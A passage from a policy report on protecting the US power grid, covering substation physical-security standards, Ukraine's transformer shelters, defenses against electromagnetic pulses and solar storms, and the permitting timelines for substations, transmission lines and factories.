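An owner that finished its assessment on the last permitted day, October 1, 2028, would have to write its plan by the end of June 2029 and could complete the final review in late November 2029. Construction could start before the review ended, but the standard sets no deadline for completing the work. The owner sets its own timetable, and auditors check whether the owner follows it. If construction took two years, the walls would be ready in mid-2031, about eight and a half years after the Moore County attack.

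There is a reasonable case for letting owners set the dates, because a uniform deadline would be too slow for some sites or impossible for others. One site may need only cameras, while another needs a wall that can't be built without a long outage on a heavily loaded line. An upper limit with exceptions would suit both. For instance, it could require temporary barriers within 90 days of the plan and let owners schedule the permanent ones.

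Regulators can put some pressure on owners through audits. *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element* (Mejia, 2026), a presentation for the body that enforces the standards in Texas, lists physical security among this year's priorities for compliance monitoring, including the threat evaluations and the plans.

### What the standard leaves out

Transmission substations operating at 500 kV or more are covered automatically. Those between 200 and 499 kV have to connect to at least three other substations and score more than 3,000 points, with 700 for each line of 200 to 299 kV and 1,300 for each line of 300 to 499 kV. A 345 kV substation with three such lines qualifies, and a 230 kV substation needs five:

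3 × 1,300 = 3,900

4 × 700 = 2,800

5 × 700 = 3,500

Planners can add sites to the list if they matter to the grid's operating limits or to nuclear plants. The owner of a listed substation must assess the risk, but needs a security plan only if the assessment finds the substation critical.

The standard does not cover smaller substations. Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* explains that the Moore County substations were part of the local distribution system, so state regulators oversee them and FERC and NERC have no authority over them. The attack therefore led to a stricter assessment that did not cover the substations attacked. The standard also applies only to transmission owners and operators, so a company that owns only a power plant has no duties under it for the step-up transformers there.

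Morgan Lewis' *Registered Entities Expect a Significant Increase in NERC's Focus on Physical Security* (2023) notes that FERC has long worried about coordinated attacks on major substations. The assessment, however, removes only one substation at a time, together with any neighbor within 1,500 feet. Ten substations may all pass because the grid could survive losing any one of them, even if losing all ten at once would black out a region.

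Testing every combination of substations would be impractical, because fifty substations make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and more than 2.1 million groups of five. Engineers could instead test a few hundred of the worst-looking combinations, but the results would amount to a target list and need very tight security.

Secure the Grid Coalition's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) asked FERC for a stricter way of choosing critical sites, based on the up-to-date models that grid operators use. CIP-014-4 partly meets this request by requiring simulations and written methods.

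In its report, NERC rejected a minimum level of protection for all transmission substations. It argued that a fixed baseline ignores the practice of designing protection around the attack a particular site is likely to face, and would not stop a sophisticated or coordinated attack. NERC preferred a mix of security measures, spare equipment and readiness to respond. The Rural Blog's *Grid manager's review does not recommend more security for electric substations* (2023) adds that NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, told FERC that cost was a major concern.

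Cost is the stronger argument against securing substations widely. If basic fencing, lights and cameras cost $500,000 a site, equipping 10,000 sites would cost $5 billion. The same money would buy 500 spare large transformers at $10 million each, which would help after any kind of damage. The cost is not prohibitive, at about $34 for each of 145 million customers, but a regulator would still have to ask whether the security equipment would improve safety more than the spares.

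The other arguments against a minimum level of protection are weaker. Utilities could still add more protection where a site needs it, just as engineers exceed the building code where the ground is unstable. A minimum would not stop a trained team, but most reported incidents don't involve one. Setting a modest minimum for the larger sites and spending the rest of the money on spares and repair would answer most of NERC's objections. Substations like those in Moore County would still not be covered unless the states adopted the minimum too.

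### Ukraine's shelters

Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system on October 10, 2022. Since then, the Ukrainian government and Ukrenergo, which runs the transmission grid, have been enclosing transformers while under attack. Ukrainian officials describe three levels of protection. They keep much of the detail secret, so the times below are approximate and cover the whole program. A single site could take much less.

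| Level | Construction | Meant to stop | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sandbags, concrete blocks and wire baskets filled with earth or stone, around the transformer | Fragments from nearby explosions | Weeks at a site, and a few months across the main substations |
| Second | Reinforced concrete structure enclosing the transformer | Direct hits by attack drones | A year or more, mostly in 2023 and 2024 |
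| Third | Much heavier concrete structure | Missiles | Largely unfinished after two years |

The first level of protection spread quickly because it needs only common materials and little design work. It protects only against attacks from the side, so a drone falling on the transformer from above would still destroy it. But most of the damage from a near miss comes from fragments that puncture the tank or the radiators, and baskets of stones stop many of them.

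The second level requires building shelters over transformers the size of a house. Each shelter has to avoid touching the transformer's high-voltage connections, let its heat out, and allow crews in for maintenance. Contractors had to build the shelters beside working equipment while Ukraine was short of labor and under repeated attack. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who ran Ukrenergo until September 2024, has said that these shelters took direct drone hits and saved the transformers inside.

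Kudrytskyi had an interest in saying so, because the government faulted him for protecting the grid too slowly when he lost his job. Two independent members of Ukrenergo's supervisory board resigned over the dismissal, which they called politically motivated. Photographs or inspection records of the damaged shelters would settle how well they performed, but Ukraine has good reason not to publish those during the war.

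Missiles carry several hundred kilograms of explosive and a typical attack drone carries tens, so the third level needs far more concrete. Ukraine relied mainly on air defense against missiles. No American utility is planning for missile strikes, and the time and money would be hard to justify for any threat short of war.

Shelters also leave much of the grid exposed. Breakers, switches and the conductors that join them stay in the open, although crews can replace most of them sooner than a large transformer. Power plants are too big to enclose. Russian strikes in spring 2024 disabled about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, and long rolling blackouts followed even where the substations still worked.

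Wartime contracts make the cost of each shelter hard to establish, but a break-even figure doesn't require it. If a shelter costs $3 million and the transformer $10 million, the shelter pays for itself on the replacement price alone when it prevents a loss at three sites in every ten:

$3 million ÷ $10 million = 0.3

Few American substations face odds anywhere near that high. But the calculation leaves out the years of waiting for a new transformer, which could cost far more than the transformer itself if the substation is critical.

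Ukraine's experience applies most directly to gunfire. A barrier that stops fragments will generally stop rifle bullets if it is thick enough and stands between the gunman and the transformer, and Ukrainian crews put up such barriers in weeks. American utilities would need permission and clear plans to work that fast. In a few days per site, an engineer could mark on a drawing of each important substation where baskets can stand without blocking the radiators or coming too close to live conductors. The utility could also store the empty baskets folded flat and sign a contract with a nearby quarry for fill. A crew could then start work the day a warning came.

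## Protecting the grid from electromagnetic pulses and solar storms

Solar storms and nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere can drive currents through power lines into transformers at many substations at once, and walls can't keep these currents out. A nuclear pulse can also damage the electronics that control the substations. The equipment that blocks these currents is small and cheap compared with a transformer. American utilities have installed little of it, partly because engineers still disagree about how much damage to expect.

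### The three parts of a nuclear pulse

When a nuclear weapon explodes 40 to 400 kilometers up, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a very strong radio pulse. Slower effects follow as the explosion disturbs the magnetic field. Engineers call the fast, middle and slow parts of the pulse E1, E2 and E3. At this height, the explosion causes no blast or heat damage on the ground. The figures below come from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

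| Part | Duration | Field at the worst location | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Reaches full strength in 2.5 billionths of a second | 50,000 volts per meter | Damages electronics |
| E2 | A millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per meter | Resembles nearby lightning |
| E3 | One second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Drives currents through lines and transformers |

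E1 from an explosion 200 kilometers up would cover about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the mainland United States, though the field is weaker away from its strongest point. It reaches a substation's electronics directly, through the walls of the control building, and through cables, which pick it up like antennas and carry a surge to the equipment at their ends. The most exposed devices include digital protective relays, the small computers that detect a fault and signal the breakers to open. The surge could also jump across the insulators that hold up the lines, according to *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019).

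Ordinary lightning protection should handle most of E2. The EMP Commission, an expert panel that Congress set up to study the threat, cautioned in 2008 that equipment already damaged by E1 might be more vulnerable to E2.

E3 is about a million times weaker than E1, but a transmission line collects it over tens or hundreds of kilometers. E3 starts with a blast phase that lasts about 12 seconds, followed by a heave phase that lasts for minutes.

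A solar storm affects the grid in much the same way as E3, but it has no equivalent of E1 or E2. The charged particles that cause it reach the Earth 18 to 96 hours after leaving the sun. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016) notes that solar storms threaten the northern states more than the southern ones, while a nuclear pulse could be at least as strong anywhere in the country. Researchers estimate a 6 to 12 percent chance over ten years of a storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, the largest on record. A storm of that size missed the Earth by about a week in July 2012.

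### From a weak field to a blackout

When the Earth's magnetic field changes quickly, it creates an electric field along the ground, which acts on a power line like a battery connected in series with it. Most large transformers have a ground connection at the point where their windings meet, called the neutral. Two such transformers, the line between them and the earth below form a loop, and a current flows around it:

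current = field × length ÷ resistance

Suppose a line 100 kilometers long runs in the same direction as a field of 8 volts per kilometer (V/km), and the line, the windings and the two ground connections have a combined resistance of 2 ohms:

8 × 100 ÷ 2 = 400 amperes

The three phases share this current, so each carries about 133 amperes. On the real grid, the field's strength and direction vary from place to place. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) report *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) therefore divides every line into 10-kilometer sections and adds up the voltages.

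A large transformer normally carries several times this much current, but the induced current flows steadily in one direction, while the grid's own current reverses 120 times a second. A transformer's core can carry only a limited amount of magnetism, and designers leave a modest margin above the normal peak. The induced current uses up that margin in one direction, and after a second or two the core is full, or saturated, for part of every cycle.

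When a transformer's core saturates, its magnetic field spreads into the windings and the surrounding steel parts and heats them. The transformer also draws sharp spikes of current and absorbs much more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields without doing useful work. Grid voltage falls when reactive power runs short. The spikes also distort the current, which may cause relays to respond as if there were a fault and disconnect equipment that is supporting the voltage.

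In March 1989, a solar storm distorted the currents on Hydro-Québec's grid, relays disconnected the devices that regulated its voltage, and the grid collapsed within 92 seconds. Six million people lost power for up to nine hours. The same storm ruined a step-up transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Quebec's outage was short because most of its large transformers still worked, so operators could restart the grid once they had reconnected the equipment.

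### NERC's benchmark storm

The NERC standard for solar storms, TPL-007, requires utilities to simulate a storm that NERC expects about once in a hundred years. The chance of at least one such storm in a decade is just under 10 percent:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

The benchmark field is 8 V/km, but that figure applies as far north as Quebec, over similar rock, which conducts electricity poorly. Elsewhere, engineers multiply it by a factor for latitude and another for the ground. Around New York City the latitude factor is roughly 0.3. If the ground factor is 0.9, the field is:

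8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.2 V/km

The line in the earlier example would then carry about 110 amperes, or 36 in each phase. The standard requires a study of transformer heating only at 75 amperes per phase or more, so the utility would not need one here, though it would for the same line in the far north. Later versions of the standard added a stronger benchmark of 12 V/km for brief local peaks. This benchmark would raise the current in the line to 54 amperes per phase, still below its 85-ampere threshold for a study.

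Critics consider NERC's solar storm benchmark far too low. *EMP Progress Report* (Mabee, 2020) relays a complaint by Peter Pry, the EMP Commission's former chief of staff, that it is less than a tenth of the 85 V/km the commission recommended. But the commission's figure is for the heave phase of a nuclear pulse. The comparison therefore shows that a grid built for the benchmark storm may not survive a nuclear pulse, but it doesn't show that NERC has underestimated how strong solar storms can be.

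A better argument against the benchmark is that a storm rarer than one in a hundred years could be considerably worse. *The Chips Aren't the Bottleneck. The Transformers Are*, a post on the advocate elchonan's blog, cites a U.S. Geological Survey estimate that a Carrington-size storm would produce fields about 55 percent stronger than those of 1989. A planner should check the survey's own study before relying on that number.

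### Blocking the current

The usual remedy for induced current is a neutral blocking device, a capacitor in the transformer's ground connection that stops direct current and lets alternating current through. The device needs a fast bypass, because a short circuit would send enough current through the neutral to destroy the capacitor. A report by the engineering firm Metatech, on the website of FERC (2020), describes two alternatives. Capacitors in each phase of the line also block the induced current completely but have to handle the line's full load. A small resistor in the neutral only reduces the induced current. A 5-ohm resistor at each end of the example line would raise the loop's resistance from 2 ohms to 12 and cut the current from 400 amperes to 67.

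Blocking the neutral does not fully protect an autotransformer, the type used in the RecX trial and at many of the largest substations. Part of its winding connects the high-voltage line directly to the lower-voltage one, and EPRI explains that induced current can still pass through that part and saturate the core.

A blocking device can also push current into a neighboring transformer. Imagine three substations in a row, A, B and C, 100 kilometers apart along the 8 V/km field. Each section of line has a resistance of 1 ohm, and each substation's connection to the ground has half an ohm. With no protection, about 533 amperes enter the line at A and leave at C, and none flows through the transformer at B. If the utility blocks A, the current between B and C becomes:

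8 × 100 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 400 amperes

The transformer at A is now safe, and C carries less current than before, but B now carries 400 amperes instead of none. The device at A also has to withstand 1,000 volts, and in a nuclear pulse of 50 V/km it would face 6,250 volts. GAO quotes similar advice from an expert witness before Congress, who said that equipment that can withstand E3 should also work in a solar storm, but the reverse may not be true.

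Utilities therefore have to choose where to put a limited number of devices. Barnes, Mate and Bent (2024), in *A Review of the GIC Blocker Placement Problem*, consider neutral blocking the most promising remedy but too expensive for every substation. They found that existing methods for choosing sites could not yet handle grids of realistic size. *An ADMM-Based Approach to the Large-Scale Geomagnetically Induced Current Blocker Placement Problem* (2026) presents a method for large grids that decides whether to install a device at each site within a fixed budget, and recalculates the currents whenever a device changes their path.

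The devices may also affect distance relays, which use measured voltage and current to estimate how far away a fault is. Patel, Piesciorovsky and Reno studied this effect in *Impact of Geomagnetic Induced Current Neutral Blocking Devices*. A utility that installs many blocking devices would have to check these relays' settings, and the price of the devices doesn't include that engineering work.

### Shielding the electronics

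Protection against E1 keeps the pulse out of the control building and stops surges that arrive through the cables. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* lists surge protectors and filters on the relays' connections, shielded cables grounded at both ends, better grounding, and changes to the building. Fiber-optic cables help because glass does not pick up the pulse. Surge arresters on the power lines protect the insulation of large equipment, but they do not replace the smaller protectors inside the building.

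To decide what protection a substation needs, EPRI's engineers expose relays and battery chargers to artificial pulses in a laboratory until something fails, measure how much of a pulse the control building's walls block, and build a three-dimensional computer model of the site's lines and cables. If the modeled surge at a device exceeds what that device survived in the laboratory, the device needs protection.

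CenterPoint Energy, the Houston utility that hosted the RecX trial, put its relays in a shielded module inside an existing control building. Fiber-optic cables connect the module to shielded boxes in the breaker cabinets. The module withstood a simulated pulse of 50,000 volts per meter. This approach doesn't require rebuilding the control building, so it is probably the better model for old substations.

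Storing spare relays is an even simpler precaution. EPRI Journal (2017) reported that some utilities were keeping spare equipment in warehouses built to block the pulse. A stock of tested relays would also help after a cyberattack that corrupted the software in the working ones, so it would be useful even in an AI emergency that involves no nuclear weapon.

### What it costs and how long it takes

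GAO reported an early estimate of $250,000 for a blocking device and $200,000 for engineering and installation, or $450,000 per transformer. At that price, installing 500 devices would cost $225 million. That is about $1.55 for each of the country's 145 million electricity customers, or about the price of 22 large transformers at $10 million each. The estimate is ten years old and is based on very little experience, so the cost today is probably higher.

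No comparable figure exists for E1 protection, and EPRI undertook its pilot projects partly to produce one. Control rooms for whole regions are at the expensive end of the range, costing tens of millions of dollars according to EPRI Journal, and protecting them against a pulse adds significantly to that.

Utilities rarely publish how long this work takes, so the times here are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act. The retrofit times assume that a supplier has the devices available.

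| Measure | Hazard | Existing site | New construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Solar storms | Months to write and practice | Same |
| New relay settings | E3 and solar storms | 6 to 18 months | No added time |
| Surge protectors, filters and grounding | E1 | 1 to 2 years | Little added time |
| Shielded relay module and fiber-optic cables | E1 | 18 months to 3 years | Little added time |
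| Neutral blocking device | E3 and solar storms | 1 to 2 years | Little added time |
| Shielded regional control room | E1 | 3 years or more, often as a new building | Several months on a project of 2 to 4 years |

A new substation's completion time depends on its transformer, which can take four years to arrive. The utility can order a blocking device and install shielded cables during that wait, so protection adds cost but almost no time. At an existing substation, the utility has to study the site, order the parts and schedule an outage before crews can connect the equipment. GAO also reported that adding protection later generally costs more than including it in a new design.

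Operating procedures are the only defense on the list that a utility can carry out after a solar storm begins. The U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration can issue a watch one to four days before a storm arrives, and a satellite a million miles away measures the storm itself 15 to 60 minutes before it reaches Earth. Operators can postpone maintenance, start extra generators and reduce the load on vulnerable transformers. A nuclear pulse would leave far less time, possibly none, because a missile can reach detonation altitude in minutes.

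### Why experts disagree about transformers

The EMP Commission's 2008 report made more than 90 recommendations, most of them to the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. The commission warned that one pulse could damage control systems and large transformers over so wide an area that recovery might take months or years. *How Trump grid orders ran aground* (Behr, 2020) describes how the commission's supporters built on this warning, describing a scenario in which the country loses power long enough for ordinary life to break down.

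The Electric Power Research Institute concluded, more mildly, that one high-altitude explosion would put only a limited number of transformers at risk of heat damage (EPRI, 2017). Its larger study, released in April 2019, drew on three years of laboratory tests and modeling (EPRI, 2019).

It found that E3 alone could black out several states through voltage collapse but would not immediately destroy transformers across the country. E1 could damage relays and communications over a wide area. The two together could cause a regional blackout but not a national one.

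EPRI reran the transformer calculation in 2022. Its engineers simulated a single explosion over each of 11 locations, calculated the current in tens of thousands of transformers, and estimated the temperature of the hottest point inside each one. Because they didn't know the internal design of individual transformers, they ran 89 heating models for each and kept the worst result. They also assumed that the grid stayed up throughout, which prolongs the heating, although a real grid might collapse first. The table gives the number of transformers at risk for the worst of the 11 locations.

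| Assumed E3 field | Heating models and transformer condition | Transformers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | The 5 models of the 2019 study | 21 |
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | All 89 models | 49 |
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | 88 models, leaving out one autotransformer design | 21 |
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | All 89 models, every transformer in good condition | 11 |
| Department of Energy, 25 V/km | All 89 models | 1 |
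| Department of Energy, 50 V/km | All 89 models | 8 |

The 50 V/km field does less damage than the 35 V/km Los Alamos field because it covers a smaller area. Its peak covers only about 1,000 square kilometers, a circle about 36 kilometers across, so a 100-kilometer line could not lie entirely within it. The Los Alamos field also changes direction over time.

The commission and EPRI disagree partly because they assumed different pulses. The commission's 85 V/km is 2.4 times the peak in EPRI's main scenario, and induced current rises in proportion to the field. EPRI also counted only heat damage from one explosion, but an attacker might use several, and a transformer might fail because damaged relays did not protect it from an ordinary fault. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), a critique in OTH Journal by members of an Air Force-linked task force, praises EPRI's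 relay tests but warns that the grid would never be effectively protected if policymakers relied on EPRI's method and conclusions.

EPRI's calculation is the more transparent of the two, and several of its assumptions exaggerate the damage. But utilities fund EPRI's work and would also pay for the protection. Nobody has settled the question by running a large transformer at full load with the expected current in its neutral. Pry claimed that Duke Energy offered the government a transformer for such tests and that the government ignored the offer. One test would show whether the heating models are roughly right, though it would not represent every design.

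Even the milder estimate puts 49 transformers at risk in the worst case, enough to strain the supply of spares. EPRI expects repairs to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities have protected their electronics against E1. In November 2020, just one of its 19 pilot substations had finished protection in service, while 14 others had completed their assessments and were still in design. E1 protection is the better first purchase because recovery depends on the electronics and both sides agree that they are vulnerable.

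### Reports, orders and missed deadlines

In 2016 GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had not decided which of its offices was responsible for electromagnetic risks. It also found that the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy had not worked with industry to set research priorities or test protective equipment. Officials ranked a nuclear pulse below more likely events such as natural disasters and cyberattacks. An industry association told GAO that without threat information its members could not justify the expense of protection to shareholders or regulators.

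On March 26, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13865 to speed up protection against electromagnetic pulses. It gave agencies 90 days to plan ways of reducing a pulse's effects, and the Department of Energy a year to publish benchmarks for a pulse's strength and shape, which engineers need before they can specify equipment. A month earlier, George Baker, a former adviser to the EMP Commission, had told senators that power companies feared protection installed early might become obsolete if it didn't match later standards.

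The Department of Energy published its benchmarks on January 11, 2021, about nine and a half months late. They gave the E3 field's strength and how it changed over time, but not how it varied by location. EPRI had to take that from a commission report and a private conversation with one of the commission's experts.

The Department of Homeland Security's first status report, due by March 2020, came out that August. The department said it had identified the energy and communications sites at highest risk, and that its models had taken longer than expected because it needed to validate them. Mabee, a campaigner for grid security, complained that the report was four pages long and that most of the actions in it predated the order. For example, the department had published its list of critical national functions three weeks before the order.

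Behr attributed part of the delay to staff departures and a lack of White House attention. Nobody had the authority to settle the scientific dispute or decide who would pay. He asked Bill Lawrence, NERC's chief security officer, when utilities might install pulse defenses, and Lawrence said he had no answer.

### Fifteen years to a storm standard

The US grid has a mandatory standard for solar storms but still has none for nuclear pulses. In May 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write the solar storm requirements in two stages. Utilities first had to write operating procedures, which was quick. They later had to assess their vulnerability under TPL-007, whose first version FERC approved in September 2016.

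| Step under TPL-007 | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Assess the grid against the benchmark storm | Start of 2023 |
| Write a plan to fix any failure | Start of 2024 |
| Finish fixes that need no new hardware | Two years after the plan, so the start of 2026 |
| Install hardware such as blocking devices | Four years after the plan, so the start of 2028 |

A utility that used all the time allowed would finish installing its hardware almost 15 years after FERC's order, and it could apply for an extension. Each part of the schedule is defensible on its own, because engineers needed new models and data on the ground, but the assessments took far longer than the construction will.

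The standard requires a plan only if the simulated storm causes the grid to fail, for example through voltage collapse. If a study finds that a transformer would overheat, the owner must describe possible remedies but has no deadline to carry them out. Secure the Grid Coalition (2025) argues that the industry designed the standard so that utilities could comply without doing anything. That intent is hard to prove, but the scaled-down field makes it easy for many owners to pass. NERC could respond by publishing how many plans utilities have written and how many devices those plans include.

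The coalition reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relied on the standard, citing it on May 7, 2025, when it denied a petition about reactor safety in a long blackout. The commission also stated that 80 percent of the highest-voltage transformers resist induced currents, which the coalition disputes. Even if that figure is right, a particular plant's step-up transformer may be among the other 20 percent.

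### What utilities have installed since 2021

The clearest public example is the first neutral blocking device at the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the West. WAPA's *Protecting the grid from solar storms* reports that the agency energized the device at White Substation in South Dakota in November 2022. WAPA's maintenance staff installed it. There is little public evidence of later installations, though utilities may not disclose them for security reasons.

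Recent solar storms have done too little damage to force action on hardening the grid. The grid kept working in May 2024 during the strongest storm in more than twenty years. Sobieszćzyk, Davis and Love (2026), in *What a Solar Superstorm Could Mean for the U.S*, report that the storm of November 11, 2025, caused only minor disruption, including a 30-minute loss of high-frequency radio across three continents. They expect a Carrington-size storm to threaten the Midwest and the East Coast most, with blackouts that could last days or weeks in the worst case.

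Advocates expect far worse. Fox News' *The Sun is stronger than our electric grid*, an opinion article from February 2026, warns of hundreds of ruined transformers and outages lasting months or years, and calls blocking devices proven and affordable. The devices do block the current, but utilities lack experience with dozens of them on one grid, where each changes the currents at neighboring transformers. A federal utility such as WAPA could gain that experience by fitting the devices to every suitable transformer in one area, and could then publish the costs, the relay problems and the measurements from the next few storms.

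## Permits and construction

Walls, blocking devices and shielded cables mostly go into sites that utilities already own, so they need little permission to build. A second power line to a city that depends on one vulnerable substation can take more than a decade to approve. New substations and transformer factories fall in between. Faster permits would help some of these projects much more than others, because utilities are often waiting for equipment at the same time as they wait for a permit.

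### Work inside an existing substation

A utility that replaces a transformer or builds a wall on its own land usually needs only local permits, such as a building permit or permission to exceed a height limit. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires a federal environmental review if a federal agency owns the land, pays for the work or has to issue a permit. There are three levels of review. An agency can apply a categorical exclusion to a type of work it has already found harmless. If it is unsure about the effects, it writes an environmental assessment. A project likely to have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, which takes the longest.

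About 99 percent of federal reviews stop at one of the two shorter levels, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The council has no government-wide figures for how long the shorter reviews take, but the Department of Transportation's environmental assessments averaged 9.6 months. That average leaves out the slowest assessments because it covers only those begun and finished between 2021 and 2023. The Department of Energy has long had a categorical exclusion for additions inside an already developed site, so a federal utility such as WAPA can usually install a blocking device without writing an assessment.

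Nobody collects national figures on local permits. The hypothetical utility allowed 12 months, which is probably more than a wall behind an existing fence needs. Its transformer took longer than that, but a utility that wants only the wall doesn't have to wait for a factory, so the local permit may well be its longest step.

### New and enlarged substations

A utility that needs a new substation first studies where the grid can accept one, then finds and buys the land. It may need local zoning approval, a state certificate, or a federal permit if it has to fill a wetland. Crews then level the site, bury a mesh of copper wire to ground the equipment, pour foundations, and put up steel supports and a control building. They install the transformers and breakers next, and technicians wire and test everything before connecting the site to the grid. Enlarging a substation takes the same work on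 a smaller scale, but crews have to build around live equipment.

Land and approvals take perhaps one to three years where neighbors don't object. This is a rough estimate, since no agency publishes the figures. Suppose they take 24 months, construction takes 12 and the transformer takes 48. With six months for the specification and four for installation, the project takes:

6 + max(48, 24 + 12) + 4 = 58 months

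The permit has a year of float, so only approvals that dragged on for more than 36 months would delay the project.

### New transmission lines

A long transmission line crosses many people's land and often several states. According to Resources for the Future's *Transmission 102*, the developer usually needs federal approvals first, where the line crosses federal land, and then approval from each state's utility commission. It also has to buy rights of way from landowners or acquire them through eminent domain, the legal power to take land for a public purpose with compensation. Landowners and community groups can sue at several points. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* notes critics' complaint that one state can block a line its neighbors support. Most states exempt short lines from state review, according to the R Street Institute's *State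 Permitting Challenges*.

The best American data come from Manitius, Cavert and Kelly (2024), *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting*. They counted 947 new lines of at least 115 kV and at least five miles that entered service between 2010 and 2020. They also found 33 lines, excluding four that developers canceled, with a full environmental impact statement under way or finished in those years. These were equivalent to 3.5 percent of the new lines but 26 percent of the miles, because they averaged 192 miles in length, compared with 26 miles for the new lines.

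| Reviews | Period | Start and end of the clock | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statements, all agencies | Finished 2010–2018 | Public notice to final statement | Median 3.2 years |
| Impact statements, all agencies | Finished 2019–2024 | Public notice to final statement | Median 2.8 years |
| Impact statements, all agencies | Finished 2024 | Public notice to final statement | Median 2.2 years |
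| Impact statements for transmission lines | In progress or finished 2010–2020 | Public notice to final decision | Median 3.7 years, average 4.3, range 1 to 11 |
| Transportation Department assessments | Begun and finished 2021–2023 | Start to finish | Average 9.6 months |

The transmission figures look worse partly because they measure time to the agency's decision, which usually comes 2.8 months after the final impact statement. Measured the same way, all impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5, so power line reviews were about as slow as other reviews. Both measures start with a public notice, so they leave out earlier planning and studies, which may have taken developers years.

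Reviews take nearly five months longer for each extra 100 miles of line, but length explains only about a sixth of the variation. Federal agencies took 4.7 years to review the 24-mile Hooper Springs line in Idaho but only 2.4 years to review the 224-mile Great Northern line in Minnesota. Disputes over particular places probably explain much of the remaining variation.

Construction takes less time than the federal review. Crews clear access roads, pour foundations, put up towers, string the wires and connect the line to a substation at each end. Of 15 finished lines that Manitius and colleagues list, 13 were completed two to four calendar years after the last federal decision. A line with a median review and three years of construction would therefore take 6.7 years, not counting any earlier planning or later state approvals.

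Some planned transmission lines are never completed. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Variables Affecting Power Transmission Infrastructure Projects*, Wu, Silverman and Fell (2024) studied more than 1,300 lines planned between 2005 and 2023. Lines that crossed a state border were about 7 percent less likely to be completed than other lines. Strong regional planning and state support also led to markedly more lines being built in places such as Texas and New York.

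### SunZia, from proposal to power

SunZia is a 550-mile transmission line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006, and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land on the route, announced an environmental review of the project in May 2009. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who championed the project, has published a timeline of the later steps.

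The Defense Department accepted the bureau's preferred route in 2011, on condition that part of it moved north. In May 2012 it withdrew its support, saying the line would interfere with missile tests at White Sands. The bureau finished its impact statement in June 2013, but the dispute lasted until May 2014, when the two sides agreed to bury five miles of the line. The federal government approved the line in January 2015.

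New Mexico's regulators then rejected the line. Mondaq's *New Mexico Public Regulation Commission Denies SunZia's Proposed $2 Billion High-Voltage Transmission* (2018) reports a 4–0 vote on September 5, 2018, though Heinrich dates the rejection to 2017. The commission said the application did not specify the route precisely enough. The developers worked out a new route with conservation groups and applied to the Bureau of Land Management again in December 2020. Albuquerque Business First's *After key approvals, construction on massive wind farm on pace to begin* (2022) reported that Arizona and New Mexico approved the project in November 2022. The bureau approved the new route in May 2023 and granted the land rights on June 15, seven weeks after the original target on the federal Permitting Dashboard.

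The owner also had to repeat an engineering approval because it had replaced two planned alternating-current lines with a single direct-current line. WECC, the western reliability body, restudied the effect on neighboring lines from July 2022 to May 2023, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026).

Construction of the SunZia transmission line began in September 2023. The Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups sued in early 2024, arguing that the government had not properly consulted the tribes about historic sites in the San Pedro Valley. A judge refused to stop the work, ruling that the claims came years too late, according to Fortune. An appeals court revived the case in May 2025 (Montoya Bryan, *Appeals court revives challenge to $10B SunZia energy transmission project*, Associated Press).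 The owner still energized the line that year, and it went fully online in June 2026.

| Period | Main activity | Years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 to January 2015 | First federal review and the dispute with the Defense Department | 5.7 |
| January 2015 to September 2018 | Land grant, then application to New Mexico and its rejection | 3.6 |
| September 2018 to December 2020 | New route | 2.3 |
| December 2020 to May 2023 | Second federal review, state approvals, reliability study | 2.4 |
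| May to September 2023 | Land grant and preparations | 0.3 |
| September 2023 to June 2026 | Construction and testing | 2.8 |

Manitius and colleagues put SunZia's review time at 7.6 years, although 14 years passed between the first notice and the last decision. They seem to have added up two reviews, of 5.7 and 2 years, and left out the gap between them. A strict two-year deadline would have cut about three and a half years from the first review and none from the second, so the project would still have taken more than 13 years from the notice.

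SunZia is an extreme case, but other lines have also been long delayed. Ansolabehere, Bergquist and colleagues (*How Grid Projects Get Stuck*, 2024) studied four long-distance lines and found that projects their developers expected to finish in a decade had gone on for most of two decades.

### New factories

A transformer factory needs land with the right zoning, an air pollution permit for its paints and solvents, and approval for its drainage. Most factories avoid federal environmental review because they are on private land, although a federal grant can trigger a review. States compete for factories and often offer sites that already have zoning and utility connections.

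Hitachi Energy broke ground on its South Boston plant about nine months after announcing it. Permits therefore took at most a fifth of the project's total time, and some of those nine months went to design and contracts. The wait for manufacturing equipment is much longer, at two to four years.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies over how much detail a NEPA review needs, and ruled that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects that a new one might encourage. For a power line, this could mean a shorter review and less risk of losing in court, particularly over the effects of power plants that would use the line.

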